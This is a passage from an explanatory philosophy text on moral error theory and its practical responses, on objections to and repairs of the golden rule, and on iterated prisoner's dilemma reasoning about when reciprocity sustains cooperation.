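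In the lifejacket case, doing only your fair share may be good, but saving nine more lives is far better, so you should keep throwing them. The hybrid theory also permits the large net, because the extra benefits outweigh the value of keeping to the rule. But it can still forbid a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Operating would save a net four lives, so the theory has to treat refusing to kill as worth more than those four lives from the surgeon's point of view.

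The theory can give these answers because it does not fix how much virtue is worth. It turns into act consequentialism if virtue is worth very little and into rule consequentialism if virtue is worth a great deal. Its defenders can choose a value that fits our judgments about particular cases, much as Hooker can when he decides how much priority to give the worst off. But someone who doubts those judgments has no reason to accept that value.

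## Keeping moral rules because they are useful, not because they are true

Rule consequentialists assume that everyone's good counts, but someone who doubts moral truth can doubt that too. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie denies that there are objective values but still recommends a moral code, as a device for limiting the harm people do because they care so little about most other people.

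### Mackie's device

Mackie gives two main arguments against objective values. In the argument from disagreement, he holds that moral codes vary because ways of life vary. For example, he thinks people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not because they noticed a fact that polygamists missed. In the argument from queerness, he says objective values would be unlike anything else we know of. Merely recognising one would have to move people to act, whatever they wanted, and we would need a special faculty to detect it.

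Neither argument stops Mackie from judging things by a standard. Judges at a sheepdog trial can be right about which dog did best, even if nobody is objectively required to care about herding. In the same way, Mackie can say that one code is better than another at making up for people's limited sympathies, but not that making up for them is objectively good.

Mackie illustrates the need for a code with two soldiers, Tom and Dan, who hold neighbouring posts. Each has a fair chance of surviving if both stay and a worse chance if both run. But each improves his own chances by running, whatever the other does. If they care only about their own survival, both will therefore run, although both would be safer chained to their posts. Mackie thinks a tradition of honour can also keep soldiers at their posts.

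Philosophers disagree about what Tom is supposed to believe about honour. Mackie says that people can keep their moral views while regarding them as "simply attitudes and policies with regard to conduct". Richard Joyce, another error theorist, takes this to mean that they can keep their moral beliefs. In *The ‘Now What’ Problem for Error Theory*, Lutz (2014) suggests that Mackie may have wanted to replace those beliefs with something else. In *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, Kalf (2018) also reads him as a reformer. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* goes further, arguing that for Mackie moral values do exist, but only as products of our own concerns.

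The last reading makes it easiest to see how the second half of the book follows from the first, because Mackie would deny only that we discover morality, and would then explain how to make a morality. But Tom would then know that soldiers invented honour to keep one another from running, and knowing this might make him more likely to run.

### What "should" can mean after error theory

"We should keep morality" sounds like a moral claim, and if it is one, error theorists have to reject it along with all other moral claims. McPherson and Plunkett (2025) point out in *After Metaethics* that what we should do with moral thought is itself a normative question.

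Lutz answers that the "should" is instrumental, meaning that keeping morality would serve goals a person already has. Foot similarly thought that moral demands depend on people's ends. Lutz appeals to goals that nearly everyone shares, such as having true beliefs and getting along with friends. Joyce also approaches the question by weighing advantages and disadvantages, which he measures by how far people's preferences are satisfied.

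Only error theorists who limit their theory to morality can give this answer. Some others deny that there are any normative facts, and it is unclear what they could mean by advising anyone to do anything.

### Continuing to believe

Jonas Olson recommends conservationism, the position that error theorists should go on believing in daily life that stealing is wrong, and think about their error theory only in settings like the seminar room. One argument for this is that people already have moral beliefs, which guide their decisions and help them cooperate, and keeping those beliefs takes no effort. Lillehammer, reviewing *The End of Morality* (2019), describes conservationists as thinking that the general usefulness of moral thought outweighs the value of avoiding false beliefs.

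To show that people can believe something while knowing it is false, Olson imagines a politician who is a notorious liar and a brilliant speaker. You know you shouldn't believe her, but you find yourself believing her while she speaks. Olson says you have the belief in mind during the speech but still hold the opposite belief in the background. Lutz replies that you have simply changed your mind, and will change it back when the speech is over.

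Lutz's description seems more natural, but conservationists could accept it and recommend changing one's mind in this way whenever it is useful. People sometimes do this. For example, a gambler may know that past rolls don't affect the next one and still feel sure at the table that a six is due. Lutz objects that this wavering is itself a drawback, since most people dislike it.

A more serious difficulty is that people will be most likely to remember the error theory when following a moral rule goes against their interests. Someone about to keep a burdensome promise has a strong motive to recall that promises do not really bind anyone. Olson's example shows at most that a false belief can survive for the length of a speech, not that it can survive when the believer would benefit from giving it up.

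In 2019 Björn Eriksson and Olson proposed a more flexible policy, "negotiationism", which lets error theorists decide when to take part in moral talk and when to avoid it. Under this policy, people have to keep judging whether morality is worth using, and one supposed advantage of moral belief was that it spared them such calculations.

### Pretending to believe

Joyce thinks it would be harmful to make ourselves believe what we have good evidence against, because a policy of aiming for true beliefs serves us well. In *The Myth of Morality* (2001) and *Morality: From Error to Fiction* (2024), he recommends treating morality as a useful fiction, a view called fictionalism.

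The main benefit Joyce claims is self-control. Gerritsen (2022) explains in *The Second Revolution of Moral Fictionalism* that Joyce thinks people who see an act as morally required feel that it must be done, and so are less likely to give in to temptation. Suppose a shopkeeper can overcharge a customer by £5, but would lose £100 in trade if people found out. If they find out one time in ten, each attempt gains £5 and costs £10 on average, so honesty is more profitable. But a shopkeeper tempted by the £5 may decide that this particular customer will never notice, while one who just thinks "that would be cheating" doesn't start the calculation.

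In the 2024 book, Joyce adds that moral thinking ends deliberation and signals loyalty to a society's values. He compares the pretence to watching a film at the cinema, where people know they are sitting in a room full of strangers but the film distracts them from it. Similarly, someone may become happier by forgetting about happiness and collecting stamps as if stamps mattered for their own sake. Joyce thinks error theorists can become absorbed in morality in this way. They do not really believe it, because they would still deny it if asked seriously.

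#### The evidence for a useful pretence

In *Moral Fictionalism* (2011), Joyce offers some general evidence that a pretence can influence people. Stories affect our moods and motivations, advertising jingles get us to spend money, and smells or untidy rooms can alter our moral judgments. He admits that the usefulness of moral fictions is "an empirical matter that has been only gestured towards".

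Evidence of this kind makes it plausible that a pretence has some effect on behaviour. But to support self-control, the effect has to last when someone badly wants to do the opposite. If a smell can change our moral judgments, they may be rather easy to shift, which gives some reason to doubt a theory that relies on them to help people resist temptation.

#### Whether a pretence can bind

Lutz argues that fictionalists face a dilemma, because either people believe the moral fiction or it does not change what they do. Lutz thinks someone who refrains from stealing only because of a fiction has mistaken it for reality, like a theatregoer who runs onto the stage to save the princess.

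The comparison is a little unfair to Joyce, because the shopkeeper has a good reason to be honest even without the fiction, while a theatregoer has no reason to rescue an actor. Joyce makes a similar point about Janet. She knows that her pretence serves her well, so she has no reason to drop it lightly, and if it collapsed she would still have reason to pursue her hobby.

But this defence works only when honesty benefits the person being honest. Suppose people find out about overcharging only one time in fifty. Each attempt then gains £5 and costs £2 on average, so an honest shopkeeper would be giving up £3 each time for a rule they regard as invented. Joyce could say that the general habit of honesty is worth more than this, and for people who are bad at estimating risks it may be. But a free rider who estimates them well doesn't have this reason to be honest. The defence is even weaker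 for Tom, since running away improves his chances whatever Dan does.

Morris (2025), in a review of Joyce's *Morality*, finds a tension in Joyce's fictionalism. Joyce wants moral rules to feel beyond question, but he also wants fictionalists to revise any rule that stops being useful, which he counts as an advantage over real belief. Morris thinks people who know they can revise a rule will feel less bound by it.

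In *What Should Fictionalists Say About…?*, a contribution to a symposium on the 2024 book, Ingram adds that morality is a poor distraction from moral error theory. Stamps can easily take Janet's mind off happiness because they have nothing to do with it. Using moral thoughts to forget that morality is false is more like taking up hat collecting to forget that you are going bald. Ingram accepts that people whose pretence fails will usually still have practical reasons to keep their promises.

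Ingram also worries more than Joyce about deception. Joyce compares moral talk among believers to a harmless white lie, and says that in a society of only fictionalists it would deceive nobody. But an error theorist today lives mostly among believers. Ingram wonders how patients or clients would react if they discovered that their doctor or lawyer used moral language without believing it. Even if fictionalists are trustworthy, they could lose other people's trust, which is one of the main benefits morality is supposed to bring.

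### Giving morality up

Abolitionists think error theorists should stop making moral judgments altogether. They reject the conservationist and fictionalist assumption that morality does more good than harm.

In *Morality* (2011), Garner quotes Ian Hinckfuss's claim that moral societies produce "elitism, authoritarianism, guilt complexes, ego competition, economic inequality and war". In 1987, Hinckfuss argued that moral beliefs make conflicts harder to resolve and help the rich and powerful exploit the poor and weak. He judged moral societies partly by happiness, satisfaction and self-esteem.

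Garner explains how morality might make a conflict worse. If you think your opponents are evil, compromising with them seems like surrender. If you think criminals deserve to suffer, you may support punishments that do nobody any good. He suggests that people notice their moral judgments, keep some to themselves, and learn to replace them with other thoughts. Instead of telling others what their duties are, people can say what they want others to do and why. Garner expects most people to find this no harder than cutting down on swearing.

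Critics of morality can point to some research. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) reviews psychological studies of how moral convictions bias people's thinking and damage relations between groups. Political polarization is one of its main examples. Morris cites a 2016 study by Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee, which found that people and countries that put more emphasis on morality in daily life tend to be more favourable to violence. Eight of the ten countries with the least emphasis on morality had below-average support for violence, while seven of the ten with the most had above-average support.

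These findings are a good reason not to assume that morality is beneficial, and Morris uses them only to show that. We can't infer from them what would happen if people gave morality up. Living in a dangerous or badly governed country might make people both more moralistic and more willing to approve of violence, and a review of the problems that moral convictions cause leaves out any problems they prevent. Morris observes that people used moral arguments both to defend slavery and to end it, so it is hard to say how either side would have fared without them.

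Lillehammer suggests looking at places where people have already tried to do without moral thinking. According to one hypothesis, the 2008 financial crisis was partly due to a culture that encouraged people in finance to think about their work in amoral terms. If that is right, it counts against abolitionism, at least in finance.

It is also unclear how much of morality abolitionists would abolish. Lillehammer notes that those in the 2019 collection seem kind and egalitarian and urge others to oppose oppression, and he asks why this isn't moralizing under another name. An abolitionist can answer that they are only saying what they want. But Hinckfuss lists elitism and inequality as harms of morality, and a member of the elite might not want to get rid of either.

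### Putting something else in morality's place

Lutz prefers substitutionism, in which error theorists replace each of their moral beliefs with a belief or attitude that involves no error. He illustrates this with Errol, an error theorist whose friend Rachel is horrified by a news report about a serial killer. If Errol were an abolitionist, he would have to change the subject or say that the killer had done nothing wrong, which could end the friendship. As a substitutionist, he can agree that the killer is awful, by which he means that he strongly disapproves of what the killer did.

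Errol does not have to pretend anything, and his opposition to murder is wholehearted. Lutz thinks this is an advantage over fictionalism, which treats people's deepest convictions as a kind of game. A relativist could instead substitute beliefs about the norms of their culture, and Svoboda, in *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists* (2015), proposes using moral language the way expressivists think everyone already does.

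Rachel will probably misunderstand Errol unless he explains himself. Lutz replies that the misunderstanding is often harmless. Suppose Steve and Rhonda are looking for four-sided figures with equal sides, and Rhonda cannot remember what a rhombus is. Steve points to a rhombus and calls it a square. He is wrong about the angles, but they both find what they wanted. Likewise, Rachel mainly wants to know that Errol shares her disgust and will not behave like the killer, and he can truthfully reassure her about both.

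Substitutionists therefore claim that attitudes and plans can do most of what moral beliefs did. Lutz supports this with examples like Errol's, not with studies of people who have replaced their moral beliefs in this way. The claim is plausible for people whose attitudes are strong and stable. Knowing the truth about morality doesn't threaten Errol's disapproval of murder, because he never thought it was anything more than his own attitude.

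It is less plausible for people whose attitudes waver. If "cheating is wrong" means only that the shopkeeper disapproves of cheating, it gives the shopkeeper no further reason to be honest on a day when he doesn't much mind cheating. It also doesn't help against someone with different attitudes. A slaveholder who approves of slavery would be speaking the truth, in this sense, if he said "slavery is right". Other people can still oppose him, and Lutz thinks that opposing attitudes provide enough disagreement for most everyday purposes. But they can say only that they want him to stop, not that he is mistaken about slavery.

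### When people's ends differ

If people's only reason to keep morality is that it serves their ends, they should also choose which morality to keep by how well it serves those ends. Gerritsen argues that fictionalists have mostly overlooked this. Joyce suggests that error theorists could carry on much as before, but a fictionalist has reason to pretend that lying is wrong only if the pretence benefits them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the moral beliefs they grew up with were also the most useful ones.

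Habit limits what people can come to feel is a moral duty. Gerritsen doubts that anyone could come to feel this way about avoiding tax, however profitable it was. But within those limits, she thinks fictionalists would end up with something like Gauthier's contract, which lacks many duties that most people recognise. Schwarz, in *Moral fictionalism, cooperation, and motivation*, agrees, and gives duties to animals and future generations as examples of the missing duties.

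The canal villagers would have the same problem. The upstream households would get their best harvests if everyone pretended that Code A was right, and the downstream households would get theirs if everyone pretended that Code B was right. An adviser who considered only each group's own ends would therefore tell the two groups to promote different fictions.

Schwarz thinks the problem is worse than Gerritsen allows, because nobody chooses a fiction for a whole group. Each person can choose only their own fiction, and for someone who cares only about themselves, the most useful one is that nothing matters except their own interests. If everyone reasoned like this, they would all be worse off, just as Tom and Dan are when both run.

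Schwarz's best reply on the fictionalist's behalf is that most people are not selfish and want other people and animals to do well, so a fiction that protects others would serve their ends too. But some of those desires may depend on the moral beliefs that error theorists tell people to give up. A parent would presumably go on loving their child without believing that the child had any moral value, but someone who stopped believing that people born two hundred years from now matter might not go on wanting them to have good lives. Schwarz doesn't see how fictionalists can separate the desires that rest on moral beliefs from those that do not.

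## The golden rule as a test of conduct

The golden rule also starts from what people want, but it uses each person's desires to limit how that person treats everyone else. In its best-known form, the rule is to treat others as you would want them to treat you. People can apply it to a single act without estimating the effects of a whole moral code or first deciding whether there are moral facts.

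### The rule and its spread

Many early versions of the golden rule are prohibitions. Confucius teaches in the *Analects*, as quoted in *The Golden Rule: Gold or Fool's Gold?*, "What you do not want done to yourself, do not do to others." The Book of Tobit contains a similar Jewish prohibition. The rabbi Hillel, a contemporary of Jesus, said that his own negative version was the whole of the Law and the rest was commentary. In Matthew 7:12, Jesus gives the positive form, telling people to do to others what they would have others do to them.

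The positive form seems to require more than the negative form. An upstream farmer on the canal could obey the negative form by leaving the neighbours' gates alone, but might have to help them dig out silt to obey Jesus's positive one. According to Tapper's *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?*, Harry Gensler, a philosopher who has defended the rule at length, thinks the difference is only in the wording. "Help people in trouble" can become "Do not leave people in trouble". This rewording works if leaving someone in trouble counts as doing something to them, which people who prefer the negative form may well deny.

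Gensler calls the golden rule a global standard that nearly every religion and culture endorses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* is much more sceptical. It finds only a family resemblance among the sayings that people collect as versions of the rule, since some are about charity or forgiveness and others about belonging to one human family. On its account, the golden rule proper comes mostly from parts of the Jewish, Christian and Chinese traditions.

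Even if every society had the rule, they could still disagree about how to behave. Later Confucians interpreted it through existing social conventions, so that each person received the treatment that suited their station. A believer in equality could recite the same words and condemn those conventions. The rule's spread can also be explained without assuming a moral truth. People who live together have to get children to notice how their behaviour affects others, and asking "How would you like it?" is an obvious way to do it. The rule's spread does provide a starting point for argument, because many people who share little else already accept some version of it.

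### Three ways to read it

Suppose your neighbour refused to help with your harvest last year. Now rain is coming, and he asks for help with his.

As usually worded, the golden rule is to treat others as you would have them treat you, regardless of how they have treated you. Tapper notes that quite a few commentators call it a rule of reciprocity. If that means you should return what you receive, you can refuse to contribute once the other side defaults, because in a reciprocal arrangement each side gives and benefits in turn. Wong's norm of reciprocity works this way.

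If the rule means that you should imagine yourself in the other person's place, you should probably help your neighbour, because with rain coming you would badly want help. But this reading leaves open whether you should imagine being in his field with your own tastes and beliefs or with his.

The rule can also be read as a demand for consistency in what you permit. On this reading, you can refuse someone and stay at home as long as you would let them refuse you without complaint. Marcus Singer argued in 1963 that the rule requires us to judge everyone's conduct, including our own, by the same standards. Philosophers who defend the rule have mostly developed this reading, because the other two have obvious problems.

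### The objections

#### People want different things

George Bernard Shaw advised against doing to others as you would have them do to you, because their tastes may not be the same. Under the golden rule, someone who loves broccoli would have to serve it to guests who hate it. In *Universalism in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), Onora O'Neill asks whether masochists' willingness to suffer would make sadism right. She doubts that being willing to endure something yourself can make it permissible to do it to others.

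The objection that people have different tastes, in broccoli for example, is easy to answer. Understanding Humanism, a teaching website, gives the example of buying crisps for a friend. You should buy the flavour she likes, even if you prefer salt and vinegar, because you would like her to buy the flavour you like. Tapper adds that the objection has limited scope, since people share a great many wants.

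If we go by the other person's tastes, however, the rule requires us to do whatever that person would like, even when they want something they should not get. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that imagining their position is then also a poor method, because we could usually just ask them.

#### The criminal and the judge

A judge who imagines herself in a convicted murderer's place would want to go free, so the golden rule seems to require her to release him.

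Immanuel Kant criticized the golden rule in a footnote to his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He had proposed that people should act only on principles they could will as universal laws, and he did not want readers to confuse this with the golden rule, which he quoted in its negative form and called trivial. He argued that the rule could not be a universal law because it provides no basis for duties to oneself. It also provides none for duties of kindness, because many people would gladly give up others' help if this excused them from helping, or for the strict duties people owe each other, because a criminal could use it to argue against the judge. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a German scholar's opinion that Kant's objection almost succeeded in invalidating the rule.

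The complaint about kindness is hard to answer. A healthy, wealthy person who would rather nobody helped anybody seems to satisfy the rule while doing nothing for others. The complaint about the judge is weaker, because she can imagine being one of the people the murderer might kill next, as well as being the murderer. But she then needs some way to decide between the two places, and the rule in its ordinary form does not contain one.

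#### People who do not reciprocate

Tapper imagines two neighbours, Flanders and Simpson. Flanders tries to live by the golden rule and helps Simpson whenever he can. Simpson accepts the help, gives nothing back and sees no reason to change. Most people would think Flanders free to help someone else instead. But Flanders still wants others to treat him well, so the rule seems to require him to keep helping Simpson. If Simpson is malicious, Flanders may end up helping him do harm.

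Tapper thinks defenders of the golden rule face a choice. If Flanders must go on helping, the rule rewards wrongdoers. If he may stop, we need a second rule about who deserves help, and that rule must come from an idea of justice that the golden rule doesn't supply. Tapper quotes Archbishop Whately's remark that the golden rule presupposes a knowledge of justice.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that nothing in the rule requires victims to suffer quietly. Flanders can object that Simpson is taking advantage of him, just as Gandhi and Martin Luther King condemned their opponents' actions without seeking revenge. It also suggests that the rule suits small groups, where everyone notices and pressures those who take more than they give. The rule may usually work this way in practice, but the pressure comes from a norm of returning like for like that the neighbours also accept.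 The encyclopedia admits that the rule has helped to legitimise abuse, and that some churches and clergy have used it to encourage wives and mothers to put up with mistreatment.

#### Who counts as "others"

The people who first taught the rule often had a limited group in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the command in Leviticus to love your neighbour as yourself concerned fellow Jews, and traditional societies generally understood "others" as people of one's own class, gender, occupation or family. Some versions included more people. Jesus's parable of the Good Samaritan, for example, is about helping a stranger from another ethnic group.

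Kowalik observes in *The Golden Rule as It Ought to Be* that historical versions of the rule do not specify who the "others" are, which allows unlimited exclusions. A slaveholder could follow the rule scrupulously while applying it only to other slaveholders. The golden rule has one advantage over a bargain for mutual advantage: it does not restrict "others" to people who can offer something in return, so it can cover infants and animals. But people have to decide whether to include them before applying the rule.

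### Repairing the rule

#### Hare: what you can prescribe for everyone

R. M. Hare tried to derive a golden rule from the meaning of the word "ought". He did not believe in moral facts in any full sense, so his theory should suit someone who doubts them. He thought moral judgments are universalizable and prescriptive. They are universalizable in that if you make one about a situation, you must make the same one about any situation exactly like it, no matter who is in which role. They are prescriptive in that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that "she ought to do it" entails the imperative "let her do it", so anyone who sincerely accepts the judgment must want her to do it.

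In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare applies this to a chain of debts. Ann owes money to Bill, and Bill owes money to Carl (the names are added here for clarity). The law lets creditors imprison debtors who don't pay. The argument goes as follows:

1. Bill is inclined to say, "I ought to put Ann in prison."
2. If he says this, he must accept that anyone in his position ought to imprison their debtor, so Carl ought to imprison him.
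3. If he accepts that, he must accept the imperative "let Carl put me in prison".
4. He is not willing to accept it, so he can't sincerely say that he ought to imprison Ann.

Hare's argument does not require Carl, who makes the example vivid. Bill only has to imagine that he and Ann have changed places and that he has her desires.

Hare's version handles the case of the judge by requiring her to consider everyone her sentence affects. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he also explained how she could decide between them. If she fully understood what it would be like to be the murderer, she would acquire a preference, as strong as his, about what should happen to her if she were in his place. The same goes for each possible victim. She could then weigh all these preferences as if they were her own and choose the sentence that best satisfied them overall, which makes this version of the golden rule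 a form of utilitarianism.

Duxbury, a legal scholar who defends the rule as a principle of fairness, considers Hare's attempt to separate the rule from people's particular tastes the most successful. He still prefers a version from natural law theory, in which treating others as you would have them treat you necessarily means doing them good. This version would exclude both the sadist and the masochist, but only for someone who already accepts an account of what is good for people.

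Critics have doubted step 3 from the beginning. People often seem to think they ought to do something they have no intention of doing. Hare's first reply was that such people either can't bring themselves to act or are not using "ought" in its full sense. If Hare is wrong, Bill could sincerely agree that Carl ought to imprison him and still wholeheartedly hope that Carl won't.

Hare worried more about fanatics. He imagined a Nazi who sincerely wants to be killed if he turns out to be Jewish, and who can therefore universalize his judgment without contradiction. By 1981 Hare was arguing that this preference would have to outweigh those of all the victims, which is hardly credible. That may be so, but adding up the strength of everyone's preferences requires much more of the Nazi than consistency, and a Nazi who thinks his ideal matters more than anyone's preferences will not agree to do it.

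#### Gewirth: what you can rationally want

Alan Gewirth proposed in 1978 that people should do to others as they would *rationally* want others to do to them. In another formulation, they should treat others as they themselves have a right to be treated. This excludes the masochist's peculiar desires and the murderer's wish to escape punishment, provided we can say which desires are rational without assuming an answer to the moral question.

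Gewirth based his argument for equal rights on what anyone needs in order to act. Whatever you are trying to achieve, you need some freedom and some basic well-being, so you must regard them as necessary and claim a right to them. Your only ground for the claim is that you are an agent with purposes. Everyone else is too, so you contradict yourself if you deny them the same right.

The difficulty is getting from a need to a right. An upstream farmer who needs water will resist anyone who tries to take it, but he need not think that taking it would be wrong. He may see his neighbours as competitors who need the water as much as he does, and intend to win. If he never claims a right to the water, there is no right for him to extend to anyone else.

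Kowalik complains that philosophers who repair the rule in this way have replaced it with an instruction to do what is objectively right and be perfectly rational about it. The complaint is fair where desires are concerned, because the original rule relied on whatever desires people had, while Gewirth admits only those that pass a test of reason. That test now largely determines what the rule requires.

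#### Gensler: what you may not combine

Gensler's repair is more modest. In a chapter called *The Golden Rule*, he states the rule as "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." He also puts it as a ban on combining two things:

- I do something to another person.
- I am unwilling that the same thing be done to me in the same situation.

"The same situation" includes the other person's tastes and beliefs. If you hated broccoli as much as your guest does, you would presumably not be willing to be served only broccoli, so you may not serve your guest only broccoli.

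Gensler asks about your present attitude to an imagined case, not about what you would want if you were in it. Suppose a drunk friend demands his car keys. If you were as drunk as he is, you would want the keys too. But you are now willing for your friends to refuse you the keys if you are ever that drunk, so you can keep his. Likewise, the judge can sentence the murderer if she is willing for a court to imprison her should she ever do what he did. Flanders can stop helping Simpson if he is willing for others to stop helping him whenever he behaves like Simpson.

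Gensler recommends four steps: knowing how your act would affect people, imagining having it done to you, testing whether you are willing for that to happen, and then acting. *Gold or Fool's Gold?* endorses the procedure but suggests that most of us probably wouldn't take the time to follow it. Someone who skips the first two steps may pass the test only through ignorance.

Tapper thinks even this version fails. Suppose he owes you $100. He wouldn't mind if you owed him $100 and never paid, because he cares little for possessions, so he concludes that he needn't pay you. Gensler excludes desires that are immoral, unhealthy or based on false information, but there is nothing wrong with a carefree attitude to money. Tapper argues that what he would want is irrelevant, because he owes the money either way.

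Gensler's partial answer is that Tapper should imagine being *you*, who may need the $100 for rent, and ask whether he is willing for a debtor to default on him in that situation. Many carefree people would find that they are not. If Tapper is still willing, his conduct and attitudes are consistent, which is all the rule tests. The rule can show that an act is wrong, but it can't show that an act is right or explain why debts bind.

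The golden rule bans treating others in a way you would object to being treated, but it also leaves people free to choose whether to give up the conduct or the objection. A landlord who evicts families without notice, and would be outraged if anyone did it to him, can improve by the rule's standard either by stopping the evictions or by hardening himself until he would accept the same treatment.

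### The canal, seen from each place

When people use the golden rule to judge a moral code, they derive limits on conduct from desires. Those limits depend on which desires they consider and how they combine them.

An upstream farmer who imagines living in each of the valley's 100 households, and gives each place equal weight, will pick Code C for its higher average harvest, like Harsanyi's chooser behind the veil of ignorance. Another upstream farmer who imagines the same 100 places but judges each code only by the worst one will pick Code B. Both have carefully put themselves in everyone else's position, but they disagree about how to use the results, which the instruction to change places does not determine.

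A third farmer, who prefers Code A, applies Gensler's test. He asks himself whether he is willing that, if he had been born downstream, he should get 11 sacks while ten other households got 40. If he would be furious, he can't consistently support A. But if he sincerely replies that people should make the best of the land they inherit, and that he would have accepted his 11 sacks without complaint, A passes the test.

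The farmer might also imagine being his downstream neighbours with all their present beliefs. Suppose they grew up under Code A and learned as children that the first water belongs to the families upstream. They may want little more than they have, so if he takes on their desires, he will find little to object to. A code can therefore pass the test partly because the people it disadvantages were taught to be content. If the farmer instead gives them the desires they would have had without that teaching, or counts their need for grain and ignores their opinions, Code A will look much worse. But he then needs a reason to correct their desires, and "treat others as you would want them to treat you" does not provide one.

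A person who rejects universal morality can still use the golden rule to show people that they are exempting themselves from their own standards. Most people don't like to think they do this, so pointing it out often matters. The rule works much less well against someone who applies harsh standards to everyone, themselves included.

### Whether it is an argument from outcomes

John Stuart Mill thought the golden rule contained the complete spirit of utilitarian ethics. O'Neill replies that this is true only if each person asks what they would want after considering everyone else's desires. If each person is also given equal weight, the rule leads to the same result as Hare's. The rule without O'Neill's condition tests only whether one person is willing to accept a particular act or policy, and does not rank outcomes.

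The test still depends heavily on effects, because most of what people are unwilling to undergo would hurt them. But people also object to things that don't harm them. You might be unwilling to have a neighbour secretly read your letters, even if the neighbour would never repeat a word and you would never find out. The golden rule then forbids you to read the neighbour's letters. A consequentialist can reach the same verdict by counting every frustrated wish as a bad outcome, but then "better effects" means little more than "what people want".

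Someone could also defend the rule itself by its effects, as one part of a code worth teaching. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its main role as psychological. When a mother asks a self-centred but sensitive child, "How would you feel if someone did that to you?", she is teaching the child to notice other people, and the rule can help with that without being a complete theory of right and wrong. Tapper doubts that the rule can make anyone more benevolent, because a selfish person who thinks hard about wanting good treatment may just go on wanting it. Both claims could be true, since the question might work on a child who already cares a little about others and fail with an adult who doesn't. To learn how often it works, we would have to watch what people do after they are asked.

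### Whether consistency is a moral demand

You can want to take your neighbour's water and want your neighbour not to take yours without contradicting yourself, because the wishes are about different events and both could come true. The golden rule must therefore require more than consistency if it is to rule out taking the water. If it required only consistency, it could bind even people who reject every moral claim, since they have as much reason as anyone to avoid contradicting themselves.

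Gensler gets an inconsistency by adding beliefs about what is all right. His argument is roughly this:

1. If you are conscientious and consistent, you will not do something to another person unless you believe that it would be all right.
2. If you are impartial and consistent, you will not believe that unless you also believe it would be all right for someone to do it to you in the same situation.
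3. You will not believe that, if you are consistent, unless you are willing for them to do it.

The argument is good, but it applies only to people who try to live by their moral beliefs. Hume's sensible knave can ignore its first step, because he does not care whether cheating is all right. An error theorist may have no moral beliefs to be consistent with. Hare's argument has the same limit. It stops Bill from saying that he *ought* to imprison Ann, but he can still have her imprisoned without claiming that he ought to.

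People who do make moral claims also have some leeway, since they can argue about what makes two situations the same. The rule "Whoever farms upstream may take water first" contains no names and applies to everyone. A farmer who wants to show that the rule is unfair has to make the moral argument that living upstream is an irrelevant difference, which logic alone won't establish.

Kowalik tries to ground the rule in something deeper than moral belief. He argues that nobody can be a person alone, because I can understand myself as a person only by recognising others as persons who recognise me in return. If I deny the value of something essential to them, such as their capacity to act for reasons, I implicitly deny it in myself and undermine my own existence as an agent. The claim about self-understanding is plausible, but the conclusion he draws from it is much less so. Slaveholders gave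 orders to enslaved people, bargained with them and feared their revenge, so they plainly recognised them as agents. Yet they refused to give enslaved people's interests any weight, and it is hard to see how this undermined the slaveholders' own existence as agents.

W. T. Blackstone, who defended the golden rule in 1965, held that accepting it means adopting the moral point of view rather than any particular moral code. If he is right, an upstream farmer who has adopted that point of view can use the rule to work out what the point of view requires, but a farmer who hasn't will want to know how the neighbours will act over the water.

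## What repeated dealings show about reciprocity

How the neighbours treat each other over the water will depend partly on whether they expect to deal with each other again. People who meet repeatedly can repay both help and harm. Game theorists have worked out when this gives even selfish people a reason to cooperate, and their results do not depend on any claim about moral truth.

### The prisoner's dilemma

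Suppose Ines and Omar share a ditch, and each spring they each decide whether to clear their own half. Their points for the year, with Ines's first, are:

| | Omar clears | Omar does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ines clears | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ines does not | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Omar clears his half of the ditch, Ines gets 5 points by neglecting hers and 3 by clearing it. If he neglects his, she gets 1 by neglecting hers and 0 by clearing it. Neglecting the ditch is better for her whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So they both neglect it and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by clearing it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Mackie's soldiers Tom and Dan faced. Game theorists call clearing the ditch "cooperating" and neglecting it "defecting".

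Repeating the game does not give selfish players a reason to cooperate if both know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth of ten rounds, so neither can expect a reward for cooperating in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod (2000) explains that players who don't know when the game will end have an incentive to develop cooperation based on reciprocity, because of what he calls "the shadow of the future".

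### How likely the next round has to be

Let *w* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Suppose Ines and Omar both follow a rule known as grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. If Omar always cooperates, he expects 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). If he defects now, he gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when:

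Suppose two people deal with each other repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability *w* of another. Each person earns 3 per round while both cooperate. A person who defects earns 5 in that round but only 1 in every later round, because the other person stops cooperating for good. Continued cooperation pays at least as well as defection when 3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

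Tit for tat is a milder rule. Someone who follows it cooperates in the first round and then does whatever the other player did in the round before. Permanent defection against tit for tat has the same results as before, so it doesn't pay when *w* is at least 1/2. But Omar could also defect every other year. Ines would retaliate one year late each time, so he would get 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − *w*²). Cooperating is at least as good as this when:

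3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5/(1 − *w*²), so 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, so *w* ≥ 2/3.

If *w* is 0.6, for example, Omar expects 7.5 points from cooperating, 6.5 from always defecting and about 7.8 from alternating. Tit for tat needs a longer future than grim trigger to sustain cooperation, because a defector can regain the other player's cooperation after one year of retaliation.

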